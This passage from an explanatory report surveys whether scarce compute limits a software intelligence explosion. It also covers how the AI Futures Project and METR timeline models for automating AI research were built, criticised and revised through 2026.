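Another proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how many improvements each finds. If people with a tenth of the compute did almost as well as the rest, the large cut Ho and Whitfill make to their estimate to account for fixed compute would be hard to defend. The result would also have to hold for large models, so they suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep their advantage in bigger ones. Only a handful of companies could afford to run that test at the size of a leading model.

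## Whether AI researchers can make up for scarce computing power, 2025

Most estimates of r, the returns to software research, treat research as something people do by thinking. But AI developers also have to test their ideas, which takes chips. If a laboratory gained millions of AI researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might soon be waiting for experiments to finish. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, although he still thinks one is plausible.

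He describes the usual argument. The defender admits that AI researchers will eventually get all they can out of the available chips, but expects progress to continue at the high speed it has reached by then. The sceptic replies that ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last, and progress slows down again if the number of chips is fixed.

### A ceiling on the speed of research

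Economists write the objection with the same kind of formula that Aghion and his co-authors used for tasks, here with two inputs:

R = (α·K^ρ + (1−α)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is research effort, K is experiment compute, L is the labour of human and AI researchers, and α is the weight of compute. K, L and R are scaled to equal 1 at the start. As before, ρ is (σ−1)/σ, where σ measures how easily one input can replace the other.

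As in Aghion's model, a negative ρ sets a ceiling. With K still at 1, unlimited labour can raise research effort no higher than

α^(1/ρ)

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −1, the ceiling is 0.5^(−1), or 2. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows by different amounts, with α = 0.5 throughout.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
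| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

Small differences in ρ have little effect when labour increases tenfold but a very large effect when it increases far more. The ceiling also depends on α, the weight given to compute. Ho and Whitfill put compute at about two thirds of OpenAI's research spending, and using that share as α lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to under 8. Davidson treats these numbers as the speed of software progress, which in effect sets λ to 1. If λ is 0.6, a 32-fold increase in research effort makes progress only eight times as fast.

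### An argument from factories

In early 2025, Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argued that computing power was a bottleneck in AI research. Epoch researchers had earlier judged a software-only explosion about as likely as not, assuming that research needs only researchers. They now thought this assumption was probably wrong.

Nobody had estimated σ for AI research, so researchers borrowed a figure from American manufacturing, where the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval had found an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital. If labour and computing power have equal weights, that figure implies that adding labour without adding computing power could speed up research at most about fivefold. Epoch AI concluded that at 0.7 an explosion would end before software had become ten times as efficient.

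Epoch AI's second piece of evidence is that, of the software fields its researchers had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each three- to fourfold a year. An earlier Epoch AI post suggested that the two are linked because better hardware lets people explore more complex algorithms, some of which turn out to be more efficient. But a lot of money was also going into AI during those years, and it could have sped up both. Epoch AI accepts that this evidence can't establish how much researchers need the compute.

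Epoch AI also makes Jones's point that scientists have automated parts of their work without greatly speeding it up. The point is mostly about how research tasks depend on each other and has little to do with experiments in particular.

Epoch AI admits that all this evidence is of low quality and doesn't rule out a σ of 1 or more, but it treats a software-only explosion as unlikely by default. If that is right, AI could keep speeding up its own development only by helping to make more chips. That would require using AI throughout the semiconductor industry and its suppliers, so the takeoff would look more like Hanson's than Yudkowsky's.

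### Davidson's replies

Davidson doubted that the figures from manufacturing apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Their data also cover the effects of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one, and their median answer was six times.

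He also pointed out that economists find higher values of ρ over longer periods. Charles Jones has suggested that firms need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise their work within days or weeks. In the extreme case, an unlimited number of them could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, and labour would replace chips completely. Davidson knows this isn't feasible. It also makes little sense with a fixed stock of chips, because the AI researchers run on chips too.

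A stronger reply is that software progress reduces the compute each experiment needs. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, so neither input is really fixed. The sceptic can answer that progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, such as those that use 1% of a laboratory's compute, and that this number doesn't rise. Davidson responds that researchers may be able to extrapolate from much smaller experiments. He adds that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of AI chips.

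The last point is good evidence against a very strict bottleneck but weaker evidence against a mild one, because the large growth in the number of AI researchers over the same ten years may have made up for the missing experiments.

Davidson also objects that the formula treats progress as limited by its weakest part, while AI developers may need only one of several approaches to succeed. They could, for example, improve the software that lets a model use tools, or train models on data that other models have generated. A shortage of compute would stop progress only if it blocked every approach.

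He estimates ρ by considering which ceilings are plausible. He had heard that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which corresponds to ceilings of roughly 2 to 100. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because a laboratory with unlimited superintelligent researchers could optimise every part of its training process, design far better experiments and stop the unpromising ones early. A washing-machine factory could not make comparable gains. He therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

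This method works backwards from a guess about the ceiling, so it is only as good as that guess. But it replaces an obscure exponent with a question AI researchers can at least think about, which is how much faster algorithms would improve on today's chips with an unlimited number of perfect researchers. A sceptic could answer "five times", and Davidson grants that this position is worth exploring.

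He put the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40%. He defined an explosion as effective training compute rising at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. His report with Eth had assumed a ρ of 0, which he now thought was probably a bit too high.

### Four laboratories, two answers

In August 2025, Whitfill and Wu published an estimate of σ from AI laboratories themselves. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company can easily use one in place of the other, it should respond by buying far more compute per researcher. For a company that minimises its costs, the formula above implies

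ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The slope of the line is σ.

They assembled 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. When they used total research compute as K, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means that researchers can easily make up for scarce compute. They then replaced total compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

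A made-up example shows how the same facts can give both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and a company buys 100 times as much compute per researcher. A tenfold change in the relative price of compute has led to a hundredfold change in the amount bought per researcher, so σ is 2. Suppose also that a near-frontier experiment now needs 1,000 times as much compute. Each experiment then costs 100 times as much, and the company can run a tenth as many per researcher. A hundredfold change in the relative price of experiments has led to only a tenfold change in the number run per researcher, so σ is 0.5.

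Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with changes to the data or the method. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Version | σ with total compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
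| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. In practice, it would still leave a lot of room for acceleration, because it corresponds to a ρ of −0.12, and with equal weights the ceiling is above 300.

The data are poor. PitchBook, a business database, supplied the staff numbers, which don't separate researchers from salespeople. Many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu based their research compute figures on a single press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year.

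This weakens the second estimate most, because it fixes the number of frontier experiments by assumption. Research compute then moves exactly in step with training compute, which the regression already controls for, so the estimate of σ depends only on how staff numbers changed with relative prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. However, if the first regression had been correct, adding training compute to it should have made no difference, and it changed the answer completely.

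Neither version allows for differences in ability between researchers, so neither addresses Davidson's point about smarter workers. Both also leave open how much a laboratory can learn from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of frontier scale are just as informative, the laboratory can run a thousand times as many on the same chips. A one-off advantage like this doesn't change the estimate of σ or the condition for an explosion. But if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating from small tests, they would keep increasing the number of useful experiments a laboratory could run without new chips.

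In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also call the evidence on compute mixed. They think the effect of scarce compute depends on whether experiments need to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at a much larger scale. Yet researchers already use scaling laws to extrapolate from very small models, and further research might improve the method.

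### What laboratories spend on experiments

Epoch AI estimates, based on press reports of investor documents, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of this went to the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. Denain and Wu (2026) compared these figures with those of two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before going public, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

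| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest covers experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released, so it is an upper limit on the share spent on experiments. It is also a share of spending, and the share of calculations is probably lower because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

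For OpenAI, this remainder is about nine times as large as the final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu used a ratio of one third. (OpenAI's "training" category evidently includes a lot of experimental work.) The error wouldn't affect their estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

Companies that follow the leaders should need fewer experiments, because they can copy what has already worked. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

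Heavy spending on experiments is evidence about α, because it shows that compute matters a great deal at present. It doesn't show what would happen if labour became almost free, which depends on ρ. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects the leading company to devote 35% of its compute to experiments and only 5–10% to running its AI researchers, but still forecasts very rapid progress.

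Laboratories can also move chips from one use to the other. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share is unknown, so the new share could still be small.

### How one number reverses a forecast

Ho and Whitfill allowed for fixed experiment compute by multiplying r by a third. In the substitution formula, the multiplier depends on how much labour there is:

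s = (1−α)·L^ρ ÷ (α + (1−α)·L^ρ)

Progress then accelerates only if r · s is above 1. With equal weights, this simplifies to

r > 1 + L^(−ρ)

At the start of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, AI supplies roughly 900 times the previous labour (30 times the researchers at 30 times the speed). The formula then gives these thresholds.

| ρ | σ | Research effort compared with before | r needed for acceleration |
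|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 2.58 | about 300 times | 1.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 times | 2 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 times | 3.0 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 times | 4.9 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 times | 16 |

With r fixed at 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's uncorrected estimate for language models, progress accelerates if σ is 2.58, as in Whitfill and Wu's first version, but slows down if σ is 1. If σ is near zero, as in their second version, even the initial jump can't happen.

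Davidson argued that it makes little difference in the early stages whether ρ is −0.2 or 0. That is roughly true of the initial jump, since research effort rises tenfold in one case and thirtyfold in the other. But if r is 3, progress then keeps accelerating at ρ = 0, while at ρ = −0.2 it starts to slow as soon as AI has taken over the research. Even at ρ = −0.2, people would see several years' worth of progress in one year, so a bottleneck that prevents an explosion in the technical sense needn't make the transition slow.

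These thresholds assume that better software doesn't reduce the computing power experiments need. If it reduces that need at the same rate as it adds AI researchers, the number of experiments can grow as fast as the number of researchers, and the condition goes back to r > 1 for any value of ρ. Whitfill and Wu's frontier version excludes this, because more efficient algorithms also make the frontier model more capable, and the experiments have to keep up with it. A laboratory might avoid this by holding the capability of its best model constant for a while and using each improvement to reduce the computing power required for that model and experiments on it. People who agree on r and ρ can therefore still disagree about whether an explosion would happen, because they disagree about which experiments are necessary.

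Some later models do not cover this question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and explicitly leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments prevents an explosion.

### Asking the laboratories

Cunningham and colleagues judge Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. Like Ho and Whitfill, they would ideally give research teams random amounts of compute, but they would also vary labour. This is expensive, so they suggest using AI labour instead of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

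Managers' answers about doubling the number of researchers would probably not be precise enough. With equal weights, doubling would raise research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 47% if it is 2.58, and few managers could tell these apart. They might notice if extra researchers made no difference, so the survey could at least test the estimate near zero. Asking about a hundredfold increase would separate the two views much better, because research effort would double under the lower value of σ and rise 35-fold under the higher one, but no manager has seen such an increase.

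## The AI Futures and METR forecasting models, 2025–2026

Anyone who wanted to put a date on takeoff had to assume how far AI researchers could make up for scarce computing power, but nobody had a reliable estimate. The AI Futures Project, a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has published forecasts with dates since April 2025. It has revised them several times and usually given reasons, so readers can check how much of each change came from evidence.

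### The takeoff forecast in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which a leading company automates coding in March 2027 and has superintelligence by December. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives the reasoning for the timeline after March 2027. It assumes that training compute stops growing, so all further progress comes from software.

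The forecast starts with a "superhuman coder", an AI that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best programmer. With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers. Three more milestones follow. For each gap between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would take to cross it without AI, and how much the AI at each end of the gap would speed up software progress.

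| Milestone | Time people would need to reach the next one | Speed-up of software progress | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 years (15% chance of no time at all) | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years | 250 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence in every field | – | 2,000 | April 2028 |

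A century of human work fits into a few months because the speed-up grows as the work gets done. If it grows by a steady percentage, the three gaps take about five, four and two months. These estimates are very uncertain. For the last gap, the 80% interval for the time human researchers would need runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and the interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

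Most of the inputs are judgments. The estimate of four years for the first gap is an average across several scenarios for what a coder might lack, such as suitable training exercises or the ability to learn from little data. The speed-up of 5 comes from imagining a laboratory in which coding is about 100 times faster but people still choose the experiments and wait for the results. For the speed-up of 25, Kokotajlo and Lifland relied mostly on surveys of AI researchers. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast rests substantially on intuitive judgment.

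As Forethought points out, this method relies less on r, the returns to software research, than Davidson and Houlden's does. But Kokotajlo and Lifland needed r to allow for diminishing returns in the later gaps, and they inferred it from their guess about the first gap. They used 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another, both well above Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2. At those values, each doubling of research speed takes 64% and 78% as long as the one before, respectively.

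### What the critics objected to

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* examines the large speed-ups using Amdahl's law, the computer engineering rule that slow tasks limit overall progress. Software progress can be 250 times as fast only if no more than 0.4% of the original work still runs at its old speed. For 2,000 times, the limit is 0.05%. One answer in the discussion was that a superhuman researcher must by definition beat people at every research task, including the one that would otherwise hold the rest back. That addresses the limit from scarce skills but not the limit from slow experiments, which take just as long to run however capable the researcher is.

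Most of the technical criticism was about a companion model that predicted when the superhuman coder would arrive. One version extended a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities. METR records how long skilled people take to complete programming tasks. An AI's "time horizon" is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes with a given reliability, such as 50% or 80%. Horizons had been growing exponentially, but the model gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the last.

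In June 2025 the computational physicist titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that this curve had no empirical backing and that the choice of function was arbitrary. To see why that matters, suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at a minute or a month. If each doubling is only 5% shorter, that takes 80 months, and it would be hard to tell the two rates apart from a few years of noisy measurements.

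Lifland, who had put the probability of superexponential growth at 45%, replied with two arguments. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so the trend has to bend upwards if such an AI is ever to exist. And it seems easier to get from century-long tasks to thousand-year ones than from one-day tasks to ten-day ones. He agreed that the exact function was fairly arbitrary. His arguments are reasonable, but they don't establish when the trend would bend, and the forecast depends on that date. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, agrees that the curve is suspicious and describes setting its probability to about zero when trying out the code.

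titotal also complained that the forecasters had replaced a fitted curve for one set of AI research tasks with their own guesses. Lifland defended this, because the fit levelled off at a score of 0.5 when known solutions already reached 1.0. He conceded other points. Those guesses were inconsistent with the horizon trend, one of the arguments for the superexponential curve was bad, and a graph the group had publicised did not show a typical run of the model. The group paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes.

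A harsher reader thought someone who picks a sensitive function and parameters that feel right might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland admitted he had probably tuned the parameters to his existing views to some extent, but said the modelling had also changed those views. Another commenter suggested treating the supplements as a check that the scenario didn't contradict reasonable assumptions. That seems the fairest reading, and it means the model and its makers' opinions shouldn't count as two separate pieces of evidence.

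### Coding, taste and the feedback loop

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier models with a single one, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model uses the same equations throughout, but the project describes it in three stages because different parts of it matter at different times.

In the first stage, AI takes over programming, ending with the "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of human programmers. This milestone is a little easier than the superhuman coder, which also had to be very fast and cheap. The model extends METR's horizon trend to find when it reaches the length that the user thinks corresponds to an automated coder. It then adjusts that date for slower growth in chips and staff, for the help AI already gives to research, and for a possible upward bend in the trend.

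Coding tasks can barely substitute for each other in the model, which sets ρ at −2 and so gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of one third. Even with 90% of the tasks automated and unlimited AI labour to do them, coding output can rise at most 32-fold. The share of automated tasks follows an S-shaped curve that would level off at 105%, so AI eventually becomes capable enough to do all of them.

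More code is useful only if there are chips to run it on. The model's median ρ between labour and experiment compute is about −0.15. Unlimited labour could then raise research effort about 100-fold if the two inputs have equal weights, but only about 15-fold if compute has two thirds of the weight. Further automation of coding makes less difference as a company approaches this limit.

The second stage therefore concerns research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Researchers with better taste get more out of the same chips. Lifland's median estimate was that the best researcher at a leading company gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher, and Kokotajlo's was 4 times. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and companies no longer need human researchers. It goes quickly if the automated coder already has good taste,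 or if taste improves fast as effective compute grows.

In the third stage, AI improves itself. The next milestone is an AI researcher that exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median. That puts the AI three gaps above the median. If each gap multiplies the value a researcher gets from an experiment by 3.7, the AI gets 3.7³, or about 51, times as much as the median researcher. With a factor of 4, it gets 64 times as much.

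The fastest takeoffs in the model usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which research keeps accelerating through better taste alone, with no more chips and no better coding. Whether this happens depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median values,

length of each doubling relative to the last = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

Here 0.315 represents the growing difficulty of ideas and 0.248 the improvement in taste. Each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last, so the loop slows down. It would speed up if the second number were larger than the first, which is the same condition as r > 1; here r is about 0.79. But the inputs are so uncertain that doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* forecast. Takeoff can also be quick without a taste-only singularity, because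 the supply of chips keeps growing in this model, unlike in its predecessor.

Most of the difference from the earlier takeoff forecast comes from how fast AI's taste improves. The group estimated this from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills. The distance from the village idiot to Einstein, an old subject of argument, is now an input to the model, so people who disagree about it will get different takeoff forecasts.

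### Where the forecasters overrule the model

AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's parameter values are grounded in data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. It still defends building the model, partly for Davidson's reason that readers can see and change the assumptions. It also argues that people find it hard to combine many considerations in their heads, and that a model helps the forecasters decide which arguments deserve attention. The group thinks extrapolating measured trends has probably worked better in the past than intuition alone.

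Lifland and Kokotajlo both adjust the model's output to reach their own forecasts. With Lifland's parameters, the model gave late 2030 as the median date for the automated coder. He moved this to 2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* model and thought events had justified it.

He adjusted takeoff in the other direction, raising the chance of getting from the automated coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%. He did this because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, and doesn't let companies switch to research that needs fewer experiments. He raised the chance of a takeoff in under a year only from 26% to 30%, because new factories take time to build.

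Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides. His intuition was that automated coding couldn't be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model. He trusted the model less on takeoff than on dates. He expected little evidence about takeoff speeds in the following year. He thought disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about particular parameters.

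### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa of METR thought the new model was too complicated and depended far too much on the shape of the time horizon trend. Changing the one parameter that bends the trend could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He built and wrote up an alternative in about 15 hours and published it in February 2026 as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. His model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't use time horizons.

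In the notation of the research equation, Kwa's model is

dA/dt = (L/(1−f))^a · C^z · A^(1−β)

where L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. As in Davidson's model, people move to the tasks that remain. The share f depends on effective compute:

f = 1 / (1 + (H/(C·A))^v)

H is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Kwa assumed that AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks in January 2026, and that software was improving fivefold a year.

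Kwa made three assumptions that slow progress down: AI never automates all of the research, tasks cannot substitute for one another (σ = 0), so the remaining ones fully limit overall progress, and capabilities have no built-in tendency to grow faster than exponentially. His choice of σ = 1 between labour and computing power works the other way, because it puts no ceiling on what more labour can achieve. Lifland had avoided this value because it implies that unlimited chips would bring unlimited progress. Kwa found that implication less absurd than Lifland did, and thought the choice made little difference because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period.

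The median date for 99% automation is in 2032, which a hand calculation can roughly reproduce. At the midpoint of Kwa's range for v, going from 50% to 99% automation takes about half a million times more effective compute. If effective compute grew 13-fold a year from the assumed starting point (fivefold from software and 2.6-fold from chips), automation would reach 99% in the second half of 2031. The full model's date is slightly later because chip growth slows after 2029 and ideas get harder to find, which more than offsets the help from AI.

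The model cannot produce a software intelligence explosion. With the stock of chips fixed, growth could accelerate only if a·v exceeded β, and within Kwa's ranges a·v is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3. Even so, in most of his simulations AI software becomes at least a thousand times more efficient by 2035, and research output grows by a factor of 300 to 3,000.

The forecast depends mainly on β and v. Kwa found that both would have to be unfavourable to push 99% automation past 2036. He concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before then, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. This is a strong claim to base on one family of models that share most of their inputs. Kwa also saw no good way to test the model against past data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

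Kwa left research taste out of his model and limited his forecast to when AI takes over research. In the model, automating 99% of research multiplies labour a hundredfold, but with parameters in the middle of his ranges, this by itself makes software progress only about 2.6 times as fast. If superhuman taste makes research far more efficient, takeoff could be much faster than his curves show.

### What moved the dates

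The AI Futures Project's largest revision towards later dates came with the December 2025 model. With median parameters and a superexponential trend, the *AI 2027* model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one put it in December 2031. (The old model gave September 2028 with an exponential trend, so the group describes the shift as roughly three to five years.)

About three of the five years came from changes to the model's structure. The old model had in effect set β to zero, which assumes that software improvements never get harder to find. It had also overestimated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding, partly because of a bug, and had left out experiment compute. Slower projected growth in chips and staff added another year. Revised parameters added the last year, about 0.6 of which came from new measurements of time horizons.

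*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that newspapers made the revision look larger by comparing the scenario's 2027 with the new model's median. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later because they thought AI might take much longer and couldn't arrive much sooner. Their own views also changed much less than their model. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out. By the end of 2025 he had moved to late 2029, and Lifland had moved from 2030 to 2032.

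The dates then moved earlier again. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. The main reason was that METR's new measurements showed horizons doubling faster. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. With horizons doubling every four months, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

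By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In a simplified version, uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. Kokotajlo got similar dates by extrapolating time horizons and company revenue, though he had guessed the inputs to all three extrapolations. The update also added the time needed to train a new model before it can use better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Readers noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts weren't converging, although the two shared a model and its data.

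The largest revision towards earlier dates followed in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI able to replace the best human researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The update also puts the chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. The most important new evidence was a METR report on Anthropic, from which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up the company's progress to 1.7 times its historical rate.

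| Revision | New data | Changes to the model | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025: 3–5 years later | slower horizon growth than expected (0.6 years) | harder ideas, less early help from AI, experiment compute (3 years) | slower growth of chips and staff, other parameters |
| April 2026: about 1.5 years earlier | faster horizon growth | none of importance | shorter horizon needed for an automated coder (Kokotajlo) |
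| August 2026: slightly earlier | surveys of coding uplift, company revenue | two new ways to set the date, training time | weight given to each method |
| November 2026: AI researcher likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic | simple extrapolations, filtered simulations | how far to trust the report and each method |

The model failed badly to predict the 1.7-fold acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the version with Kokotajlo's parameters had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. Meanwhile, they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold figure, which gave a median arrival date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. This filtering is sensible if the model's structure is right and some parameters were wrong. If the structure is wrong, the filtering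 selects unlikely parameter settings that happen to match the observed acceleration, and what those simulations show afterwards is weak evidence about the future.

They also used several simpler extrapolations, most of which pointed to the second half of 2027 and one to mid-2028. The agreement among these extrapolations is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the data came from one company. But the forecast doesn't require AI to speed up research any further. A straight-line extrapolation of the recent improvement in research taste already gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027.

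In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the original scenario with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the scenario's time horizons were more than 110 times as long as those the companies observed in real work. A factor of 110 is nearly seven doublings, which would take more than two years at one doubling every four months. If those data are representative, the scenario has predicted benchmark results much more accurately than AI's performance on the work that is supposed to drive takeoff.

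Another objection is that AI could automate AI research without soon matching experts in other fields. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that faster research at Anthropic is evidence that AI will automate AI research. But people who expect superintelligence much later often think that other fields will delay it, for example because data on them are hard to collect, and METR's report contains no evidence about that. The AI Futures Model derives general ability from research ability through a conversion that its makers call very rough. A sceptic could therefore accept the model's date for the superhuman AI researcher and still reject its odds for AI that matches experts in every field.

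## Models of partial automation and feedback loops, 2026

Many takeoff models describe AI progress with a single number, A, and several begin on the day AI takes over all AI research. In 2026 some researchers, most of them economists, dropped one or both of these simplifications.

The standard model measures research labour as a single total, which oddly implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli, who works at the policy research organisation GovAI, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the model, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better research than Radford. By the same logic, a laboratory could always make up for a less capable AI by running more copies of it.

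Starting from full automation poses a more practical problem, because nobody can observe how research behaves after AI has taken it over. Laboratories can already measure how quickly AI is taking over tasks, so if the condition for an explosion depends on that speed, researchers can check the condition against present data.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord questions the shape of the research equation itself. With fixed chips, that equation makes dA/dt proportional to a power of A, so growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord asked whether this still holds for an arbitrary function:

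dA/dt = f(A)

Growth ends up faster than exponential if f(A)/A rises without limit. For a singularity, the whole climb to infinity has to fit into a finite time. A small step dA takes a time dA/f(A), so the condition is that

∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity, is finite

The two conditions are equivalent when f(A) is a power of A, but for other functions one can hold without the other. If f(A) is A · ln A, the growth rate rises by the same amount with every doubling, so the nth doubling takes about 1/n as long as the first. Each doubling is faster than the last, but the total time grows without limit because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum.

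| dA/dt | Growth rate after n doublings | Length of the nth doubling | Infinite at a finite date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | constant | same as the first | no |
| A · ln A | proportional to n | about 1/n of the first | no |
| A · (ln A)² | proportional to n² | about 1/n² of the first | yes |
| A^1.1 | 7% higher with each doubling | 93% of the one before | yes |

Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If this pattern continues, there won't be a singularity, though an economist used to the standard equation would infer one. Ord admits that few functions fall between exponential growth and a singularity, and that ideas getting harder to find could easily push growth out of that range.

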